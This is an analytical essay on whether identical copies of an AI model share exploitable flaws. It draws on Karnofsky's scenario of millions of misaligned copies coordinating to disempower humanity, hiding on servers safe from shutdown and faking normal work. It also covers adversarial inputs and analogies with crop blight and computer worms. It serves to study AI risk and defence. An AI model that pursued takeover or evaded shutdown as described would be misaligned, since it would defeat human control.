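# Shared weaknesses of identical AI copies as an advantage for humans

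## The argument that copies share their weaknesses

An AI model is a file of numbers that can be run on many computers at once, and each running copy has the same abilities. Some people who study the dangers of AI conclude that misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, could overpower humanity by sheer numbers even if each were no more capable than a human. A natural reply is that identical copies also share the same weaknesses, so if humans found one, they might be able to use it to disable or mislead all the copies together.

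### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in 2022. He thought the danger remained even without a superintelligence, the system far beyond any human mind that other writers had imagined.

The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Karnofsky used estimates from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. He supposed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to train, and need about $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. The computing power used to train the system could then run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves,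 and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

Copies that do human-level work can earn money that pays for more hardware, and they can research ways to run more copies on the hardware they already have. Their population might then grow to billions.

The argument also needs the copies to share an aim. Karnofsky stipulated that they want to disempower humanity and coordinate to do it, then asked what would follow. He expected the copies to find servers safe from human shutdown, perhaps by renting them through human allies or by faking normal work on a company's machines, and to accumulate money, research and weapons from there. Spreading ownership of AI systems across many rival companies and governments would not help if the systems sided with one another, since only the totals on each side would then count. In an interview the following year, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs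 might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), he said that AI need never be smarter than the most capable people, because "unlike humans, you can just copy them".

One critic has argued in print that a large number of AIs would not necessarily have great power. The critic observes that the yearly number of academic articles has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years with no clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress, so a huge new population of researchers might not bring a huge increase in results. Physical things also take time to build. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. A respondent answered that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than a human one, and that greater intelligence can replace some experiments.

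This disagreement is mostly about time. If the critic is right, the copies are still numerous, but they take years instead of months to turn their numbers into force. That helps the reply that copies share their weaknesses, because humans could spend those years looking for them.

### The reply and its five conditions

A language model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. The model converts the text it receives into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Copies are running instances with the same weights, so two copies that receive exactly the same input compute the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines.

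Identical copies also share their mistakes. An adversarial input is an input that someone has chosen to make a model fail, though it may look harmless or odd to a person. If it works because of something in the weights, it should work on every copy that receives it in the same circumstances. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes many units fail at once. A monoculture here means a population so uniform that what defeats one member is likely to defeat most of them. The wiki page *monoculture collapse* gives the example of a nuclear plant that buys all its redundant safety equipment from one manufacturer and can lose all of it to one design defect.

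The reply to Karnofsky puts this uniformity to use. If the AI side consists of copies of one model, humans have a single opponent to study, however many times it is running. But the reply succeeds only under five conditions:

1. **The copies share a flaw.** A shared flaw is a weakness present in every member of a population because all have the same origin. For copies, that origin is a common set of weights.
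2. **Humans can find it.** They need a copy to experiment on, or else a related model close enough for transfer, which is the success of an attack on a system other than the one the attacker developed it against.
3. **Humans can deliver it to most of the copies.** An input that a copy never reads does nothing to it.
4. **It works before a patch arrives.** A patch is any change that removes or blocks a flaw, whether in the weights, a filter or the surrounding software. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them, is one way to make a patch. The exposure window runs from the first use of a flaw to the moment the patch has reached the population.
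5. **It disables or misleads the copies enough to matter.** An input that makes every copy misspell a word exploits a shared flaw, and would be worthless in a conflict.

The reply works only if all five conditions hold, which makes it more demanding than it sounds. If, for illustration, each condition had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

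Condition 4 is unusual in this setting because the copies might write their own patches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of software projects in which AI models write, defend and test the same code, gives a reason to doubt that they would do this well. The same dispositions shape what a model writes, what it detects and what it thinks to test for, so a fault can pass every stage unseen. This argument applies best to faults that have not yet caused trouble. Once an attack has visibly stopped thousands of copies, the rest have evidence of the fault and no longer need to notice it unprompted.

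No prominent text seems to make the counter-argument outright. Its parts appear in work on a different problem, the danger that uniform AI poses to the people who rely on it. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*, a typical example, concerns organisations that run several agents together (models set up to act through tools, messages or code, not only to answer questions). Agents that all run on one underlying model have the same blind spots, so their agreement may mean little, but an organisation may take it as a sign of reliability.

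Anwar and colleagues come closest to the counter-argument in a 2024 passage reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Foundationality May Cause Correlated Failures*. They call the reliance of many AI instances on the same learned components both a blessing and a curse, because similar agents may cooperate more easily but may also fail together. They have ordinary, useful agents in mind. In a conflict with misaligned AI, the effects are reversed for humans, since easy cooperation among the copies endangers them and joint failure gives them an opportunity.

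### What copies do not share

Copies with identical weights can still respond differently to the same attack, because each response also depends on the copy's context, including its instructions, its notes from earlier work and the conversation so far. A flaw is fully shared only when the attack causes failure in nearly every context that occurs in the population. Many attacks will work in fewer contexts than that. For example, an attack may work on a copy with no special instructions but fail on one whose instructions warn against unexpected messages, or whose memory holds a record of the last attack.

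Copies also differ in their tools, which largely determine what inputs reach them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent visits websites in a virtual browser. HubSpot's Breeze agents also run only on OpenAI models, but they work mostly inside a company's own databases and business tools. ChatGPT Agent could encounter a hostile web page in ordinary use, while a Breeze agent might never encounter it. So even when two products have the same flaw, condition 3 can hold for one and fail for the other.

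Random variation in the copies' outputs gives them little protection against a shared weakness. Software draws each fragment of a model's output at random from the probabilities the model computes, so two copies with the same input can write different things. *monoculture collapse* includes this variation in its list of false remedies, because varying outputs from one source are not independent judgements. If an attack succeeds on 60% of random draws, it will stop about 600,000 of a million copies, with a typical fluctuation of about 500. Sampling therefore affects which copies fail but hardly changes how many. If the attacker can repeat the attack with fresh draws, about 94% of the copies will have failed at least once after three deliveries.

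*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents played coordination games, where the payoff depends on whether players' choices match. The paper separates the similarity agents show by default from the similarity they adopt to get a higher payoff, and finds that agents adjust how alike they act in response to incentives. Copies under attack might therefore vary their behaviour on purpose, which would help against an attack that relies on predicting their moves. It would help much less against an input that exploits the weights themselves, because a copy that randomises its choices still processes the input with the same weights.

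### Independent failures and shared ones

If a million copies each have a 1% chance of failing under some attack, and the failures are independent, the expected number of failures is 10,000. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 100, so the number will almost certainly fall within a few hundred of 10,000. The chance that every copy fails is $0.01^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or $10^{-2{,}000{,}000}$.

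If the 1% instead describes a single flaw that every copy either has or lacks, there is a 99% chance that no copy fails and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of failures is still 10,000, but total failure is no longer practically impossible.

Real populations lie somewhere between. For $N$ copies that each fail with probability $p$, and where any two copies' failures have correlation $\rho$ (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the variance of the number of failures $X$ is

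$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = N\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this. When $N$ is large, even a slight correlation dominates the result, because the formula multiplies it by nearly a million.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Number of independent copies with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
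| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,500 | about 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 | 1 |

The last column is $N$ divided by the expression in square brackets. At a correlation of only 0.01, a group of a million copies is as unpredictable as a group of a hundred independent ones. Adding more copies barely changes this, because the equivalent number of independent copies levels off at about $1/\rho$.

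*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers how much a firm should set aside for losses from a fleet of AI agents. If the agents failed independently, the firm could set aside less than the sum of their individual worst-case losses, because they would rarely all fail at once. But the paper puts the failure correlation of agents that share a base model near one, so the firm must set aside the full sum. This assumption is sensible for a cautious firm but optimistic for an attacker, because differences in the agents' instructions, memories and tools all lower the correlation.

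Correlation also leaves out how bad the worst outcome could be, which matters for the reply. It determines only the spread of outcomes. Consider two populations, both with a 1% average failure rate and a correlation of 0.1. In one, there is a 10% chance that the copies all fail or all survive together and a 90% chance that they fail independently, which makes the probability of total failure one in a thousand. In the other, there is a 9% chance of an attack that stops about 11% of the copies, and otherwise none fail, so total failure is impossible. The formula gives the same result for both, but the difference matters for condition 5 because losing 11% of its copies would be a setback for a population of 300 million, while losing all of them would end the conflict.

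Humans should want the wider spread, even though the average is the same, because they are losing in Karnofsky's scenario. Steadily disabling 1% of the copies does not help against an opponent that can make more, but a small chance of stopping all of them is worth a great deal to a side that otherwise expects defeat.

Humans may also be able to improve those odds by testing attacks on a copy in a laboratory. An attack that works there is evidence about the entire population if the copies share the flaw, but not if their failures are independent. The copies outside also need not see the failed attempts. Suppose each candidate attack has a 1% chance of exploiting a fully shared flaw, regardless of how the others turned out. After 300 candidates, the chance that at least one has worked is about 95%. The true figure would be lower because real candidates resemble one another, so a long run of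 failures would make the remaining ones less likely to work. Humans would need a copy to test on, but in Karnofsky's scenario they trained the model and might well still have the file.

A shared flaw also undermines backups. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) studies defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safety measures so that one can hold when another fails. It compares seven techniques for making AI safe against seven ways in which such techniques fail. Its premise is that stacking works only to the extent that the failures are uncorrelated, so measures with exactly the same failure modes add nothing to one another. A population of copies that replaces each stopped copy with a fresh one relies on the same kind of redundancy, but the replacement has the same flaw. Humans face the same problem if they use copies of a model to guard other copies of it, because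 the guards may fail when the others do.

### How few models today's AI rests on

Condition 1 is easiest to accept where many systems run on one model, and AI in use today leans that way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, that underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, together affecting billions of users. It calls such models single points of failure because a fault in one can appear in every application that depends on it. It adds that problems are hard to fix after release because repairs disrupt operations, which affects how quickly a patch could spread.

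Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 AI agent products they studied rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from different providers, so those customers can switch if one model fails.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that few organisations can develop leading models because training one costs so much. Copying a trained model is easy, so developers spread the cost over millions of instances. If this continues, Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models and to share failure modes, security holes and biases. They also note that newer developers have recently produced strong models more cheaply, which could allow more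 organisations to compete.

These findings support condition 1 less firmly than they first appear to. The GPT family includes many versions with different weights, and a flaw in one version may be absent from the next. A count of products also doesn't show how many instances of each version are running. But models from different developers can be more alike than their separate origins suggest. Hammond and colleagues note that developers train on heavily overlapping data and use one model's output to train another. The second practice, known as distillation, may pass on weaknesses along with abilities. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that independently developed systems seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities as a result.

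Karnofsky's scenario is more uniform than the present market, at least at first. A developer trains one system, then runs some hundreds of millions of copies of it on the same hardware. Condition 1 is then about as secure as it could ever be. It would weaken if the copies received updates, took on specialised training or built successors. A population of skilled researchers with years to work could be expected to do all three.

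Humans might also weaken this advantage for good reasons. Hammond and colleagues suggest diversifying agents and their underlying models to guard against correlated failures. If developers follow that advice, hospitals and banks will be less likely to suffer the same failure, but a single input will also be less likely to stop a hostile AI population, because its members may run on different models.

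## The southern corn leaf blight of 1970

In 1970 a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop. Most of the plants shared an inherited weakness that a new strain of the fungus exploited. The epidemic is the usual example of what can happen to a monoculture. It is also close to a full-scale test of the argument about AI copies, because a single kind of attack hit a huge population with a shared flaw. Most of the crop survived, although the blight reached much of the country.

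### Why most of the corn had one weakness

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two lines. A corn plant sheds pollen from a tassel at its top and forms seed in ears lower down, so it can fertilise itself. To guarantee a cross, seed companies grew the two lines side by side and paid workers to pull the tassels off one of them.

Plants that make no working pollen remove the need for this labour. Breeders found this trait, called male sterility, in lines with "Texas" or T cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it contains the mitochondria, which supply energy and have a few genes of their own. A seed inherits these genes only from its mother plant, so every seed from a T mother inherited the T mitochondria. Other kinds of male sterility existed, but according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the T type became popular because it kept working in hot weather. NDSU's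 teaching page *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* says that until 1970 nearly all the cytoplasm used for male sterility was T. Two hybrids could therefore differ in their nuclear genes and still have the same mitochondria, much as two AI products can differ in their instructions and still run on the same weights.

The gene responsible, T-*urf13*, codes for a protein in the inner membrane of the mitochondria. Plants with this protein are male-sterile but also sensitive to certain fungal toxins and to the insecticide methomyl, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*.

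The fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight had long existed in a mild form, race O, which normally attacks only leaves. The new strain, race T, also attacks stalks, husks and ears, according to Crop Protection Network's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight of Corn* (2019). In *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, Haridas, González and colleagues (2023) trace the difference to about a million extra letters of DNA, including ten known genes for making a poison called T-toxin. They found these genes in the same arrangement in race T strains from widely separated places, which suggests race T arose only once.

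The weakness was thus a side effect of the trait that made uniform seed profitable. Seed companies had chosen the trait for its effect on tassels, but they may have had some warning of the weakness. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new strain to 1961, in the Philippines. A group of Iowa farmers later sued about sixty seed companies, alleging that company officials had known of the weakness before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* defends the industry, arguing that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology rather than a grievous error. Bruns's remark that the fungus had seldom caused serious losses before gives that defence some support, since a report of a stronger strain overseas would have been easy to discount. An AI developer that picks a model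 for its abilities may likewise copy weaknesses that nobody has tested for, or that nobody acted on when they were reported.

### The spread of the disease

Doyle's *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (2001), an online reprint of a chapter from a 1985 book, follows the epidemic month by month. In 1968 ears of corn rotted on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa, and the problem came back in 1969. In February 1970 the disease appeared in southern Florida. By 18 June it covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi, and by September it had reached Minnesota and Wisconsin in the north and Kansas in the west. The wind carried the spores, and the fungus produced a new generation every ten days. Farmers in the Corn Belt, the Midwestern region that grew 85% of the country's corn, had already planted when the spores began moving towards them, so they could not switch seed that year.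 On 1 August the Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record harvest.

The average yield fell 14.5%, from 83.9 to 71.7 bushels an acre. Some southern states lost more than half their corn. Bruns puts the national loss at 15% of the crop and $1 billion, while *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* gives about 16%, or $8 billion in current terms.

These losses are small for a crop in which most plants were susceptible. If more than half of the crop had T cytoplasm and the country lost 16%, the susceptible plants lost less than a third of their yield on average, even if all the damage fell on them. The weather explains much of this. In *Southern Corn Leaf Blight Development Relative to Temperature, Moisture, and Fungicide Applications*, Schenck and Stelter report that the blight in Florida became severe when temperatures stayed at 20°C or above and the air was saturated for at least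 six hours on several nights in a row. The western Corn Belt was dry in 1970, which limited the damage there even though the plants had the same flaw as those in Florida.

The damage also looks modest compared with normal variation in farming. *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post on crop diversity, puts the average expected loss from all corn diseases at 12%. A reader of the blog had once shown an audience about 70 years of yearly changes in US corn yields, without the dates, and asked them to find the blight year, but nobody could. The blogger took up the reader's challenge to try the same test and agreed that 1970 does not look extraordinary.

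### The return to other seed

Corn with ordinary cytoplasm did not have the weakness, so a fix already existed. Seed companies could go back to that corn if they paid workers to pull tassels again, but they needed time to grow enough seed. They raised extra seed in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by the spring of 1971 they had enough for only about 23% of the crop. Much of it went to southern states as a buffer to keep the blight from spreading north again. Companies sold susceptible seed in states where cool, dry weather had held the disease back. They sold Midwestern farmers blends that were supposed to be half resistant, though Doyle quotes one farmer who could not find the resistant corn in his blend.

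Some fields had blight again in 1971, but there was no second national disaster. NDSU notes that the replacement hybrids needed hand labour and did not perform as well as the T-cytoplasm ones. South Africa took T-cytoplasm corn out of its breeding programmes after an outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*. *Temporal Change, Frequency, and Spatial Distribution of Mating Types of Bipolaris maydis* reports that race O is now the main race worldwide. Race T lost its advantage when growers stopped planting the corn that its toxin could poison.

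Counting from the first rotted ears in 1968, the exposure window lasted about three years. Few people noticed anything during the first two.

### Experiments on diversity and disease

The epidemic alone cannot show how much of the damage came from uniformity, because nobody grew a diverse national crop beside the uniform one. Researchers in China's Yunnan Province made that comparison with rice, studying rice blast, another fungal disease. They grew glutinous varieties, which are very susceptible to blast, and hybrid varieties, which mostly resist it. Zhu Youyong and colleagues describe the trials in a chapter of Mew, Borromeo and Hardy's *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (2001).

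In 1998 farmers in five townships planted mixtures on 812 hectares, one row of glutinous rice between every four rows of hybrid rice. At 15 sites the researchers divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each variety alone, and measured how much of the grain-bearing heads the disease had killed. In the mixture, blast was 94 to 99% less severe on the glutinous rice and 1 to 25% less severe on the hybrid rice than in the plots where each grew alone. The following year the trial covered 3,342 hectares in ten townships. The glutinous rice did about as well as before, and blast on the hybrids was on average 59% less severe than in the single-variety plots. *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005) reports a later trial with similar reductions of over 90% on the glutinous rice, and reductions of 30 to 40% on the other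 variety.

Genetic difference probably does not account for all of this. The glutinous plants stood 35 to 40 cm taller than their neighbours, so their heads may have dried faster in a mixture. They also grew more sparsely in mixtures than in fields planted with them alone. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* proposes that local strains of the fungus specialise in one type of rice and do poorly on the other, which would also make mixtures healthier.

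An earlier attempt in the same county failed. In 1997 the researchers planted different varieties in adjacent plots, and the disease was severe wherever the variety was susceptible. Mixing the varieties row by row within a field, which was the farmers' idea, worked. Something similar may be true of AI. If a population consists of a few large groups, each running on its own model, an attack on one model could still stop a whole group.

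A 2012 review by King and Lively called the belief that diversity protects populations from parasites "conventional wisdom". Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, tested this belief by pooling 102 studies. In crop experiments, mixed plantings had about half as much disease as single varieties (a ratio of 0.49 across 235 experiments, with a 95% confidence interval, or CI, of 0.42 to 0.58). In experiments on other organisms, mostly invertebrates, diverse populations had about 18% less parasitism (a ratio of 0.82, CI 0.69 to 0.99). Surveys of natural populations showed no overall relationship between diversity and parasitism (an average correlation of −0.03, CI −0.21 to 0.15).

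Gibson and Nguyen suggest that crops benefited most because researchers knew beforehand how well each variety resisted disease, so they could combine plants that differed in the relevant way. This was the case in 54 of the 55 crop studies, but in 22 of the 25 experiments on other organisms, researchers combined hosts without knowing their resistance. Variety for its own sake gives much less protection, and the same would hold for differences in the instructions or memories of AI copies.

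The result for natural populations has another possible explanation. Parasites that do best against common types of host give rare types an advantage, so heavy attack can make a population more diverse. Human attacks might likewise remove the copies that have a flaw and leave those that lack it, making the remaining population more resistant to the next attack.

### Uniform populations that last

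Uniform populations share strengths as well as weaknesses, and they can do well for years. US seed companies used T cytoplasm during the 1960s without an epidemic like the one in 1970. Zhu Youyong and colleagues reported that blast was no longer a serious problem for the hybrid rice widely grown in Yunnan, because breeders had given it resistance genes.

*Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* generalizes this point. When hosts and parasites both have little diversity, the parasite's success varies greatly because each host population is either mostly susceptible or mostly resistant. Gibson and Nguyen cite an experiment consistent with this, in which host diversity reduced infection only when the parasites were also diverse. Against a single strain, mixing hosts may do more to prevent extreme outcomes than to lower average infection. The same arithmetic applies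 to correlated failures among AI copies.

Even a uniform and susceptible population can outlast an epidemic. *Converging seasonal prevalence dynamics in experimental epidemics* describes populations of *Daphnia*, or water fleas, that each began as a single susceptible clone. Infection rose and then fell during the season, although the hosts had almost no genetic differences for the parasite to act on. But *Extinction hazards in experimental Daphnia magna populations* cites field studies in Finland in which nearly half of the wild *Daphnia* populations less than a year old died out. The field researchers suggested a lack of genetic diversity and rapid changes in the environment as causes.

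Rice breeders in Japan developed versions of the popular variety Koshihikari that differ in their resistance to the blast fungus but keep its eating quality, and farmers planted the mixture on 94,000 hectares in 2005. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how managers change the mixture as they detect new strains of the fungus. AI copies might likewise try to vary their weaknesses while keeping the same abilities and aims. This may be harder for them, because breeders can work with separate resistance genes, whereas changing a flaw in a neural network may also change abilities the copies want to keep.

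### Where the comparison with AI copies fails

About 85% of the crop survived the blight, and an attack that spared as large a share of a hostile AI population would fail condition 5. But physical conditions partly limited the blight, which needed warm, wet nights to spread. An adversarial input's reach depends instead on what the copies read and what their software filters out.

Race T also arose by chance, apparently once, whereas people attacking AI copies could choose a target and test their attacks beforehand. But the fungus reproduced on the plants it attacked, so a small outbreak in Florida could grow into a national epidemic. Most adversarial inputs reach only the copies that someone sends them to, though some attacks could spread by themselves, as computer worms do and as some instructions can among AI agents.

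The largest difference is that AI copies could repair themselves. Corn plants could not identify the toxin or change their own mitochondria, so people had to do the research and replace the seed, which meant waiting for new seed to grow. In a conflict with humans, AI copies could do the breeders' work themselves, studying the copies that had failed and replacing them without waiting for a harvest. They would still need a replacement without the flaw. The breeders of 1970 could go back to ordinary cytoplasm, but an earlier version of an AI model might have the same flaw as the current one.

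## Identical software: the Slammer worm and the CrowdStrike outage

Copies of a computer program resemble copies of an AI model more closely than corn plants do, because every copy of one version contains the same code, mistakes included. In January 2003 a program called Slammer used one such mistake to infect most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending them a faulty update. In both the attack and the accident, the failure spread faster than people could respond.

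### Slammer

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer exploited a single flaw in SQL Server, a Microsoft database program, and in a related Microsoft product. The flaw, a buffer overflow, let an oversized message spill out of the memory set aside for it and run as instructions. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that a security researcher found the flaw in July 2002 and that Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. The worm appeared six months later, on 25 January 2003.

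Slammer fitted in one 404-byte message. Each infected machine sent that message to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's first report, estimated that each machine sent an average of about 4,000 messages a second early in the outbreak, and found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second.

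A simple calculation gives nearly the same speed. The internet then had about $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, possible addresses. If $N$ machines are vulnerable and each infected machine tries $s$ addresses a second, it at first finds new victims at the rate

$$r = \frac{sN}{2^{32}}.$$

With $s = 4{,}000$ and $N = 75{,}000$, $r$ is about 0.07 a second, and the doubling time, $\ln 2 / r$, is about 10 seconds. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes at the measured speed. Growth slowed because few uninfected machines remained and Slammer clogged the networks it was using, but it still reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red, a 2001 worm, infected more machines (over 359,000) but took 37 minutes to double.

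The 90% figure covers only vulnerable machines, so it leaves out every machine that already had the patch. Slammer reached nearly all the machines that had the flaw, but the figure does not measure what share of all SQL Server machines had it. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses and considered that a minimum.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) gave two reasons why so many machines still lacked a six-month-old patch. Ordinary users often did not understand their computers well enough to keep up with patches, and operators of critical systems hesitated to install anything without long testing, because patches regularly introduced new faults. Microsoft had issued 39 patches in the first eight and a half months of 2003.

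Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which was unusually easy because little legitimate traffic looked like it. By then, almost every susceptible machine was infected. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, caused flight cancellations and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Nicholas Weaver, a member of the research team, said in a news release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

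Slammer's author was apparently not an expert. Moore and colleagues found that much of the worm's code came from a published example, and that mistakes in its random-number routine kept each infected machine from ever trying large parts of the internet. The mistakes hardly mattered, because other infected machines tried the addresses that any one machine missed.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each customer's machine to watch for attacks. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small configuration files describing new attack techniques, but it acknowledges in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) that it released these without staging.

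CrowdStrike introduced the flaw in a sensor version released in February 2024. A definition file listed 21 inputs for a certain kind of check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for nearly five months because the company's tests, and the first four sets of instructions that used the new check, accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July a new file required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read the missing input, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

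CrowdStrike did have a program that checked each file before release. It approved this one because it also assumed 21 inputs.

The company sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Machines that were offline throughout were unaffected, as were Macs and computers running Linux. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, and that problems continued into the following week.

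Withdrawing the file did little for machines that already had it on disk. The sensor loaded early in startup, so a machine could crash again before it could download the correction. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for this and assigned hundreds of engineers to help. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the sensors were back online, which was within the normal weekly variation.

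The flaw remained in the sensor's code after the outage ended. CrowdStrike changed its checking program to reject any file that could trigger the crash, added the missing safeguard to the sensor's code on 25 July, and planned to release the fix for older sensor versions by 9 August. AI developers could likewise use a filter to block a harmful input long before they could remove the weakness from the model through training.

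### Two ways to reach every copy

Slammer had to find each machine separately. Its speed depended on the number of vulnerable machines, and a well-placed filter could stop it, but it needed no special access. Text that spreads from one AI agent to another would work similarly.

CrowdStrike's file reached machines through a channel that they already trusted and that the company had built to reach them quickly, so it did not have to search for them. AI copies would have an equivalent channel if they took new weights, instructions or shared notes from one source. Humans who gained control of that source could reach every copy at once, though the copies would presumably guard it well.

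Copies under attack might also damage themselves, because they would want to patch every copy immediately, and a hurried patch could introduce a new fault into all of them. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending configuration files to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups if nothing went wrong. Copies that tested patches this way would limit the harm from a bad one, but a good one would take longer to reach them all, leaving some vulnerable for longer.

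The two events met the five conditions for the reply to Karnofsky to different degrees:

| Condition | Slammer | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The copies share a flaw | Yes, in unpatched machines | Yes, in sensors from February 2024 onwards |
| 2. Humans can find it | Yes, six months earlier | No, it came to light by accident |
| 3. It reaches most of the copies | Yes, over 90% of vulnerable machines in ten minutes | Yes, among machines online during the 78 minutes |
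| 4. It works before a patch arrives | Yes, because many owners had not installed the patch | Yes |
| 5. It disables enough of them | Partly, since services failed but the machines survived | Yes for the machines it reached, but only for days |

Condition 5 is the doubtful one in both cases, because the damage was temporary. In a conflict with AI copies, a ten-day outage would help humans only if they used the time, for instance to take back the servers.

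Neither group of computers was trying to defend itself intelligently. A database program cannot notice that it is under attack, work out why or warn the others. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms had to be automatic because system administrators could not respond in time. AI copies would defend themselves automatically, so humans could not count on the slow reactions that helped Slammer spread.

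But a copy disabled by an attack cannot repair itself, just as a Windows machine that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage could not download the fix. People had to repair those machines. If an attack stopped 90% of the copies in Karnofsky's scenario, the remaining 10% might restore the others within hours, but if it stopped all of them, only humans could restore them. An attack is therefore much more useful to humans if it stops every copy.

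### The dispute over software monoculture

Eight months after Slammer, Daniel Geer and colleagues argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had become a threat to national security. Windows then accounted for 94% of the operating systems sold to US consumers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case, published their report. They noted that spare machines help against random faults but not against a weakness that all of them share, so an organisation also needs machines of different kinds. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in government or in any critical industry. Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake after the report appeared, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

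Slammer is weaker evidence for this proposal than the report implies. The report groups it with another worm, Nimda, as having attacked millions of Windows computers, but the measured minimum for Slammer was about 75,000. Slammer also didn't need a near-monopoly to spread quickly, because in the formula above, halving the number of vulnerable machines only doubles the doubling time, from 8.5 seconds to 17. A 50% limit on SQL Server might have protected the machines that ran other software, but the rest would still have been infected within minutes. Moore and colleagues estimated that a similar worm could infect 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour.

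Critics mainly objected to the cost of diversity. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets because uniform fleets are cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though a design defect could ground every aircraft of the same type. He was responding to an essay in which Geer argued that uniformity also has a hidden cost in the labour of system administrators.

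Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, later thought its analysis had serious flaws. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he points out that machines running the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. He also thought that experts could secure one system better than less skilled staff could secure two, and that having two kinds of system gives little of the protection that potatoes get from having hundreds of varieties.

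Another objection is that each additional system gives attackers another place to enter. Suppose that each of two systems has a 10% chance of being breached by a serious attack in a given year, independently of the other. An organisation that uses only one of them has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it splits its machines evenly between the two, it has a 1% chance of losing everything and an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is the same, but a total loss is a tenth as likely. If the machines trust one another, however, so that an attacker who breaks into either half can take over the other, the split organisation has a 19% chance of losing everything, nearly twice the risk of using a single system.

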